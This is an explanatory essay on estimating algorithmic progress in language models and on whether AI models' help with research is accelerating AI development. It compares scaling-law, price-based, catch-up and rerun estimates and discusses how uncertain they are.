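# Attributing Changes in Algorithmic Efficiency Trends to AI Assistance

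## How AI models improve and why the cause of a speed-up matters

The companies that develop large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use those models in their own research to write code, run experiments and look for faults in training runs. If this helps much, models should improve faster than they used to, and the speed-up should appear in measurements of AI progress. But measuring a speed-up would not be enough to show that AI assistance caused it, because the same companies are also hiring people and buying chips very quickly, and progress in AI has never been perfectly even.

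### Compute, methods and benchmarks

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run the function over huge amounts of text and adjust the parameters a little each time to improve its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI systems, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 operations (a five with 26 zeros after it).

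Researchers test what a model can do on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source program and a real bug report, and the model succeeds if its fix passes the program's own tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly full marks within two years. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated because scores can barely rise any further, however much the models improve. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires new, harder tests. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In the first half of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of that scale too, at 16 hours or more. By November, Kinniment, Shetty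 and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A developer can train a better model by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, because developers ran more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips.

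AI developers can get better results from the same compute by improving their methods. The best-known example is a change in how they split compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text, so a model half the size can train on twice as much text with the same compute. Developers used to build their models too big and train them on too little text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on far more text and got better results for about the same compute. Other developers then shifted their own compute from model size toward text.

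Algorithmic progress is the resulting fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that this compute halves roughly every eight months.

The two sources of improvement, computing power and better methods, are not fully separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence, partly by extrapolation, that most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 could come from the switch to the Transformer (the design that today's language models share) and the Chinchilla rebalancing. Both changes bring larger gains as training runs grow. If that is right, some of the apparent improvement in methods came from having more chips, and a company's methods could appear to improve faster because it bought chips faster, without any help from AI.

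### Multiples per year

Training compute grows by a factor each year, so researchers quote its growth as a multiple. At 5 times a year, one unit of compute becomes 5 after one year, 25 after two and 125 after three. Epoch AI also gives this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

An ordinary chart is almost useless for this kind of growth because the latest year dwarfs everything before it. On a logarithmic chart, such as the one Poleg draws from Epoch AI's data in *Old/New*, each step up the axis is a tenfold rise, so growth by a steady multiple appears as a straight line. The line's steepness is the growth rate, and an upward bend means growth is accelerating.

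When researchers call progress "twice as fast", they mean that the line on a logarithmic plot is twice as steep, so one year now brings as much progress as two years used to. Twice the pace of 5-fold growth a year is therefore 25-fold growth a year, not 10-fold. For example, METR's time horizons used to double every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year, and an early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the newer rate at 10-fold a year. The pace had therefore roughly doubled, from about 0.52 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, even though the yearly multiple had roughly tripled.

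On a logarithmic scale, the two sources of improvement can also be added. If the compute needed halves every eight months, efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or 0.45 orders of magnitude. If training compute also grew by a factor of 5 a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, the product of the two, which researchers call effective compute, would grow by a factor of about 14 a year, or 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15 orders of magnitude. Compute would account for about 60% of that growth and methods for about 40%. Any statement that AI caused some percentage of an acceleration relies on this kind of sum, because such percentages have no clear meaning on the ordinary scale.

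### What AI does inside a developer

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, describes the company's internal use of AI (a developer's use of its own models in its own work) and gives more figures than companies normally release. In 2023 and 2024, staff mostly asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them in. From 2025 the models could edit and run code themselves, and by 2026 they were working for hours on their own and handing parts of the job to other copies of themselves.

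As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. The amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, started to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

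Anthropic warns that the 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate by how much. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. It also makes code so easy to produce that people ask for things they would not otherwise have written, such as a web page for watching a long experiment, and these are worth less than the code they would have written anyway. Coding is also only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time before, and nothing else has sped up, a standard economic formula gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output per person from 8 times the code. Wordier code, and AI helping more with the easy parts, would bring that down to around 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his modelling.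 The pace of AI progress would rise by less than output per person, since experiments need chips as well as people.

A staff survey gives a similar order of magnitude. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, which is reasonable given that people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with the tools, which probably doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

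The help is also uneven across kinds of work. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions against reading this as a speed-up of real training runs, since much depends on how slow the starting code is. Results are more mixed for deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a good choice, models did better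 only about 20% of the time.

Later figures support this. In September 2026 Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Claude also did the rating, so the direction of the change is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. By August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe human attention as the new bottleneck, because even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

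### The feedback loop

These numbers would matter less if AI were an ordinary tool like a compiler. A better compiler makes programmers faster, but their work doesn't improve the compiler at the same rate. When an AI model helps with AI research, researchers find better methods sooner, those methods go into the next model, and the next model is a stronger research assistant. The far end of this process is recursive self-improvement, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes as the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input.

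A loop of this kind does not necessarily accelerate without limit. The parts of the work that AI does not speed up limit the overall pace, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If AI did four-fifths of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would still take a fifth of the original time, so research could go at most five times faster. Anthropic has already seen a mild version of this, with code waiting in a queue for human review. The limit rises whenever a new model takes over some of the remaining work, and it is then an open question whether each round of improvement comes faster than the last.

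The main worry is a speed-up caused by AI itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated AI research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate. People who test models for dangerous abilities, or write rules for them, would have correspondingly less time for each generation. AI developers have therefore made automated AI research one of the abilities they watch for under their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's framework has a threshold that concerns a doubling of the pace of progress, but only if AI causes it.

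### Speed-ups that money buys

It is not obvious why the cause of a doubling of AI progress matters. The amount of progress is the same whatever the cause, and a dangerous ability is just as dangerous if it came from a larger data centre.

The cause of a speed-up matters mostly because it affects what happens next. Companies have sped up progress by spending much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But outsiders can see limits to that kind of growth. A very large data centre takes about two years to build. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, and a company can grow faster than the market only while others still hold chips it can buy. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may capture a much larger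 share of the world's compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. Hiring has limits too, because new researchers add to the pace but do not make the next group of hires any better.

A speed-up caused by AI has fewer limits than one caused by adding chips. It still needs chips for experiments, but it can begin without new construction and grow inside a company before any product reveals it, and each improvement in the models can make the next one larger. An acceleration caused by chips should fade when spending levels off, while one caused by AI should continue and perhaps steepen. A regulator or safety team that guessed the wrong cause would misjudge how soon more capable models will arrive.

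People have produced large accelerations without AI doing much of the work, so it is easy to misjudge the cause of a speed-up. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. This faster growth began when, at Anthropic at least, Claude was still writing only a few per cent of the code. A single strong model can also mislead. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be the start of an acceleration, or its results might come from one unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic cannot keep repeating.

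In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's best guess was that AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Can anyone show that such a speed-up came from developers using their own models, rather than from more staff, more compute or ordinary unevenness in the trend?

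## Effective compute and how its growth is estimated

Effective compute, the measure that combines chips and methods, has a simple formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is the compute that older methods need to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute that newer methods need to reach the same level. Suppose a developer trained a model last year with 10^25 operations, and this year's methods reach the same score with 2.5 × 10^24. The efficiency gain is 4. If the developer now uses 5 × 10^25 operations for a run with the new methods, the effective compute of that run is 4 × 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^26. The new model should be about as good as one that last year's methods would have produced with 2 × 10^26 operations. Training compute grew 5-fold and efficiency grew 4-fold, so effective compute grew 20-fold.

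Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply, and that both are large enough to matter over several years. Effective compute, which combines the two, is always partly a guess about a training run that never happened, because nobody would run 2 × 10^26 operations with outdated methods just to check the estimate. The estimate also depends on which older methods serve as the reference, partly because some new methods help more in large runs than in small ones.

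"Algorithmic progress" is a loose name for growth in the efficiency gain, because anything that improves a model without adding operations counts, including better training data. In a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who worked on *Algorithmic progress in language models* prefers the term "software progress" for this reason, and suspects that most of the recent gain came from data. Developers now filter their text much more carefully, generate some of it with other models and pay outside firms for specialist training material. One supplier, Surge AI, has had more than a billion dollars in revenue. Spending on data can therefore look like algorithmic progress even when no person or AI has had a new idea.

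Most published estimates also describe pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. They capture little of post-training, when the model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems, because developers publish almost nothing about the compute they use there. The same post lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. At some of the slower rates estimated below, pre-training would take more than three years to improve that much.

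### Adding time to a scaling law

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with its halving time of about eight months. The study began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, and N and D are again its number of parameters and amount of training text. As N and D grow, the error falls more and more slowly towards a floor E. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the equation to real models.

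An equation like this describes a single set of methods. To allow for better ones, the study treated each newer model as if it had more parameters and more text than it really did:

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of training text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D for N parameters and D tokens of text, so better methods alone make effective compute grow at the rate n + d.

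The researchers fitted this equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, training text, publication date and error on long-established English text collections. They compared about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew roughly a million-fold. Effective compute would then have grown 22-billion-fold, with training compute accounting for 58% of the growth in orders of magnitude. The researchers warn that they never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain.

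They also tested whether the rate had changed over time by allowing it to change once, at the start of a chosen year, and repeated the test for several years between 2016 and 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cutoff, but apart from 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the difference was usually marginal. They add that the test could have missed a modest change. The 2.7× is therefore an average over a decade that ended before AI was writing much code. It is a reasonable baseline for progress without AI help, but it can't be used to detect that help.

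Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at more recent models and replaced the error with a capability index built from 38 benchmarks. A model's score on it turns out to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is the model's score and F is its training compute. The slope k measures how much the score rises with more compute, and b measures how good the methods are. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differ only in compute. Meta's Llama models come close, because Meta trained each generation in several sizes with the same data and algorithms. The average k across three generations was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. For any other model, b is the part of the score that compute does not explain, given this k.

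Among the models that set new records, b rose by 0.297 points a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The study's main estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given score falls 6-fold each year.

The same equation divides total progress between compute and methods. Compute that grows fivefold a year adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 points, and methods add another 0.30, so the two contribute roughly equal shares. Their sum is close to the observed rise in the record score, about 0.55 points a year.

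The estimate depends on k, which comes from only twelve models. If k is small, compute has little effect, and better methods must explain more of the rise. Using k from the two older Llama generations gives progress of 4× and 5× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the researchers don't know why. When they estimated k from all the models in their data at once, the result fell to 2.7× a year. This probably understates progress, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the equation attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20× a year.

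They also repeated the main calculation using the models with the highest b, meaning those with the best methods for their compute, instead of those with the highest scores. On that measure, progress was 9× a year.

### Following the cheapest model at a fixed level

In a simpler method that needs no equation, researchers choose a level of capability, find the first model to reach it, and list every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. They then plot the compute of these models against their release dates, and the slope of the line is the rate of progress.

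Ho and colleagues did this for ten overlapping bands of their index to check their main result. The estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The researchers trusted these figures less than their main estimate because each line was based on so few models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses this as its main method. The post, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. Scher fitted a trend line for each of twelve score levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope was 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57× a year, which the title rounds to 60×.

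The larger number, the weighted average, depends heavily on the trend line for the 45-point level, where compute appeared to fall almost 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average drops to about 25×, while the median barely changes. Scher's best guess, after allowing for other evidence, is 20×, but 16× is probably the better summary of the data.

### Dividing prices by hardware

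Developers usually keep training compute secret, but the prices customers pay for inference, or running a finished model, are public. If the price of a given quality of answer falls faster than chips get cheaper, better methods should account for most of the difference.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, but a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. The paper therefore multiplies each model's lowest price per token by the number of tokens it needed to complete the benchmark. It then keeps only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The estimated price fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science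 questions, and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

Some of that fall could be companies cutting their profit margins. To remove this, the researchers repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so that competition should keep prices close to cost. The GPQA price of these models fell 4.6× a year. Dividing by 1.43, for hardware whose cost falls 30% a year, leaves 3.2×, and the mathematics problems give 3.3×. (Epoch AI's underlying estimate is that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which is a slightly smaller fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give 3.5×.)

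The choice of models matters much more than the hardware figure. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that improved on price or score, the GPQA price no longer fell faster than hardware costs. They think this is because many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed, which is plausible. But the result means that the 3.2× describes the best-value models, not the typical one.

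This quantity also differs from the others because it measures the resources needed to run a model, while effective compute concerns those needed to train one. The two often change together, since a smaller model needs fewer resources for both, but they don't have to.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, models how fast AI could improve if AI did more of the research. Tadepalli needed to estimate the compute used to run a model in particular, because it determines how many automated researchers a company can run on its chips. The paper combines the price-based figure with three based on training: 2.7× for language models, 2.5× for image recognition, and 1.1× from an earlier set of results by the researchers who reran old methods. The pooled rate is 2.5× a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms. Although the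 estimate dates from 2026, none of the four figures covers any model from that year.

### Rerunning old and new methods

All of these methods compare models that differ in many ways at once. The alternative is to run an experiment, training models with old and new methods under the same conditions and measuring how much compute each method needs to reach the same result.

In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. They found that the amount had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year.

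For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* started with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the way it encodes the position of words or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2×. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the move from the LSTM (the design the Transformer replaced), predicted a total of 21.7×, but the measured gain from combining the changes was 7.9×. Improvements evidently overlap, so adding up a company's separate advances is likely to overestimate the total.

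The 7.9× applies to very small models. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 raises the total to about 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Most of this comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. Everything else contributes about 2.6× over the whole period, or 1.1× a year.

I trust the direction of this result more than its size. The experiments control for factors that researchers using the other methods can only guess at, but they used a tiny fraction of the compute of a real training run, and the total leaves out most improvements in data and all of post-training.

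A cruder comparison needs no new training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Epoch AI post estimates from this that algorithmic efficiency grew 2× to 5× a year.

### The estimates on one scale

The studies report efficiency growth as halving times, yearly multiples or logarithmic rates. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every h months, the yearly multiple is 2^(12/h), so a halving time of eight months means 2.8× a year and six months means 4×. A yearly growth rate of r in natural logarithms is a multiple of e^r.

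The Epoch AI post gives a guess of around 10× a year for progress once post-training is included. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Multiple per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, without the two largest changes | Training compute, reruns | 2012–2023 | 1.1× | 8 years |
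| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 15 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, all changes | Training compute, reruns and extrapolation | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates, pooled | 2012–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute, scaling law | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
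| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model, hardware removed | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 7 months |
| Amodei | Guess | 2025 | 4× | 6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Training compute, capability index | To 2025 | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | Training compute, capability index | To 2025 | 9× | 3.8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, cheapest model at each level | Training compute, median | To 2025 | 10× | 3.6 months |
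| Epoch AI newsletter | Guess, including post-training | Recent | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Scher, median | Training compute, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16× | 3 months |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Training compute, capability index | To 2025 | 20× | 2.8 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Training compute, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 57× | 2 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the eight-month halving, Amodei's figure and the price-based estimate closely agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the halving concerns the compute for predicting text before 2024, Amodei's figure is a guess, and the price-based estimate concerns the cost of running models that mostly came out later.

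### Why catching up is so much faster

Scher's figures are so high partly because they measure catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly others can reach a level that some model has already reached, and with how much less compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the leading models that comes from better methods, at whatever compute the leaders use. Catch-up progress is easy to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with a training run that nobody did, in which the leader uses today's compute with older methods.

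Catching up is easier for several reasons, the most obvious being distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early example distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually include only the small model's compute, so they show a huge gain. Distillation doesn't help the leader in the same way, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

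Distillation may not explain as much as this suggests. When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back into their main analysis, the estimate fell from 6× to about 5× a year instead of rising. But developers seldom disclose which models are distilled, so some of the models in the original analysis may also have been distilled.

Later developers also know that a capability level can be reached, and often roughly how. The first model to reach it may also have used more compute than necessary. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to pass 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same mark with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Methods did not improve that much in a week. The trend line started very high because Grok 3 used so much compute. A commenter on the post suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama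 3.1 model accounted for the whole result, but when Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell only to 44×.

The method is also likely to put a model on the line if Epoch AI has underestimated its compute, because it keeps the models with the lowest compute at each level. Scher found a few such errors by hand, and before they were corrected the analysis gave rates as high as 200× a year.

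Some of the savings in training compute are offset by higher running costs. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, an efficiency gain of roughly 40× a year. But it costs more to run, because it reasons at length before answering and so uses many more tokens, at about the same cost per token. A measure based only on training compute leaves out this added cost.

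Catch-up explains only part of the gap between 2.7× and 16×. The lower figure ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training, which produced reasoning models. Ho and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they applied both approaches to the same set of models. Their main method gave 6× a year, and following the model that used the least compute gave a median of 10×, a much smaller difference. A good part of the remaining gap between 2.7× and 16× probably comes from newer models, post-training and a different index.

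### What AI help should change

If a developer's own models speed up its research, the effect should show first in frontier progress. In the equation C = k ln F + b, the developer's b should rise faster than it used to, so that each new model scores further above what its compute would predict. (AI could also find methods that make better use of scale, which would raise k.)

Catch-up progress is a poor guide to how much AI assistance contributes to algorithmic progress. It can speed up without AI doing any research, because a leading company releases a strong model that others can learn from. It can also slow down when AI assistance is greatest, if the leader keeps its best models private and followers have less to copy. Followers also use AI in their own research, which might well affect the catch-up rate, but that effect can't be separated from the other causes.

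Not all of AI's help goes into b, either. If Claude could speed up real training runs, as it does in Anthropic's tests on small models, the company could perform more operations on the same chips in the same time. Those extra operations would count as training compute, so the help would look like the effect of more hardware.

The split between compute and methods also determines how large AI's effect would have to be to double the growth rate of effective compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 6-fold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale means 900-fold growth a year. If compute still grows 5-fold, methods must improve 180-fold a year instead of 6-fold, which is 2.9 times as fast on the logarithmic scale. With the older estimate of 2.8-fold a year for methods, they must improve 3.6 times as fast. Mistakenly using Scher's 16-fold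 figure gives 2.6 times, which makes the doubling look easier for AI to achieve than it is.

If AI help doubled the pace at which methods improve on a log scale, from 6-fold to 36-fold a year, effective compute would grow 180-fold a year instead of 30-fold, which is only about one and a half times the old pace on the same scale. An outsider watching the leading models' scores would see progress speed up by half, even though research on methods was going twice as fast.

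## How uncertain the estimates are

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The first version, from March 2024, estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year kept the 8-month estimate but had a wider interval of about 2 to 22 months, even though the confidence level was lower, at 90%. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the interval widened because the researchers recalculated it on updated data.

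Halving times of 22 and 2 months correspond to efficiency gains of 1.5× and 64× a year. If AI assistance doubled the old pace, the compute needed would halve every 4 months, a gain of 8× a year. That is well inside the later interval but above the earlier one, whose upper end was about 5.3×.

The wide interval pools results from all the versions of the equation the researchers considered. Their preferred version alone gave 6.1 months in the conference version, with a range of 3.3 to 11.3 months, down from 8.4 months in the first paper. The researchers doubt the fast end of these ranges and say they published it for transparency.

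Other estimates are also uncertain. Those collected in the Epoch AI post, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker from 2025, have error bars that together run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. In the table below, the doubled pace is the square of the central estimate.

| Estimate | Central, per year | Interval | Doubled pace | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, first version | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× (95%) | 8× | No |
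| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, conference version | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) | 8× | Yes |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× (95%) | 9× | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6× | 2–50× (95%) | 36× | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | 400× | No |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, overall guess | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 400× | No |
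| Epoch AI newsletter, guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 100× | No |

The "No" rows are not very reassuring, because the studies disagree so much about the normal pace that one study's doubled rate is close to another's central estimate. Someone who accepted the 3× figure and then measured 9× would conclude that the pace had doubled, while someone who accepted the Epoch AI post's estimate would consider it a normal year.

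### A wrong level can still show a change

Researchers might still be able to detect a doubling. These intervals describe uncertainty about the level of progress, and an error in the level can cancel out when researchers use the same method to measure two periods.

Uncertainty about k in the equation C = k ln F + b makes the growth rate of effective compute, F, very uncertain, but it doesn't affect the ratio between two growth rates. Suppose the best score on a capability index, C, rose by 0.55 points a year and then by 1.1. Dividing each gain by k gives the log growth rate of F. If k is 0.168, the rates are 3.3 and 6.5. If k is really 0.1, they are 5.5 and 11. The second rate is twice the first either way, because k cancels out.

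The cancellation is less complete for methods alone. With training compute growing 5× a year throughout, the first value of k implies that methods were improving about 5× a year before the speed-up, and the second implies 49×. The measured acceleration in methods is 3.0-fold with the first value and 2.4-fold with the second, so the estimates of the acceleration differ much less than the estimates of the rate itself.

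All this requires the error to stay the same from one period to the next, because an error that grows or shrinks will look like a change in the pace of progress. It also requires using one method throughout, which rules out comparing the 3× a year that one study found up to 2023 with the 6× to 20× that others found later.

### Compute that nobody publishes

Estimates of training compute can be far off even for old models. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, Epoch AI's database cites claims that OpenAI ran the training text through the model 12, 20 or 100 times. The database uses 20. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses 10, partly because 20 led to nonsensical results elsewhere in the calculation.

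Such an error matters more over short periods. If the compute estimate for the last model is wrong by a factor m, and the trend covers T years, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of m^(1/T). With a true rate of 6× a year and a threefold error in either direction, the measured rate would be between 5.4× and 6.7× over ten years, but between 2× and 18× over one year. AI assistance has only recently become substantial, so measuring its effect requires short periods, where these errors distort the yearly rate most. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year.

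Companies and outsiders may also count the same work differently. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post by Steven Byrnes, describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic buys more chips, connecting them lowers the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%, and engineers restore it to 60%. Anthropic might record a 1.5× improvement in methods. An outsider would see more chips at the usual efficiency and record growth in compute. Adding the company's figure for methods to the outsider's figure for compute would count the same gain twice.

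### Developers choose how much compute to use

Even with perfect records of compute, the scaling-law study's estimates would be uncertain because it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute.

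Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows why this could bias the result. The argument uses a simplified version of the equation, with only the training text D:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀)

Here β measures how much the error L falls with more text, and β_year measures how much it falls each year through better methods. The rate of progress is β_year/β. But developers decide how much text to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods tend to use more text, the estimate of β includes some of the methods' effect, so it is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they tend to use less text, because they can outperform others without more, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

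Nobody knows which effect dominates, though differing estimates of β provide a clue. Controlled experiments put β at around 0.37, while the scaling-law study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that the estimated logarithmic rate of progress is about nine times too high, and that 2.8× a year is really about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the original researchers attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between text and quality of methods was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

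A steady bias of this kind would mostly cancel out in a comparison between two periods, but not if developers changed how they decide the size of their training runs. For example, a company with a sudden lead in methods might feel less need to scale up.

### Benchmarks

The choice of benchmark and starting model also affects the rate. As a check, Ho and colleagues measured how much later models with the same compute improved on former frontier models. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 index points a year, which is 1.8× to about 14,000× a year at their main value of k.

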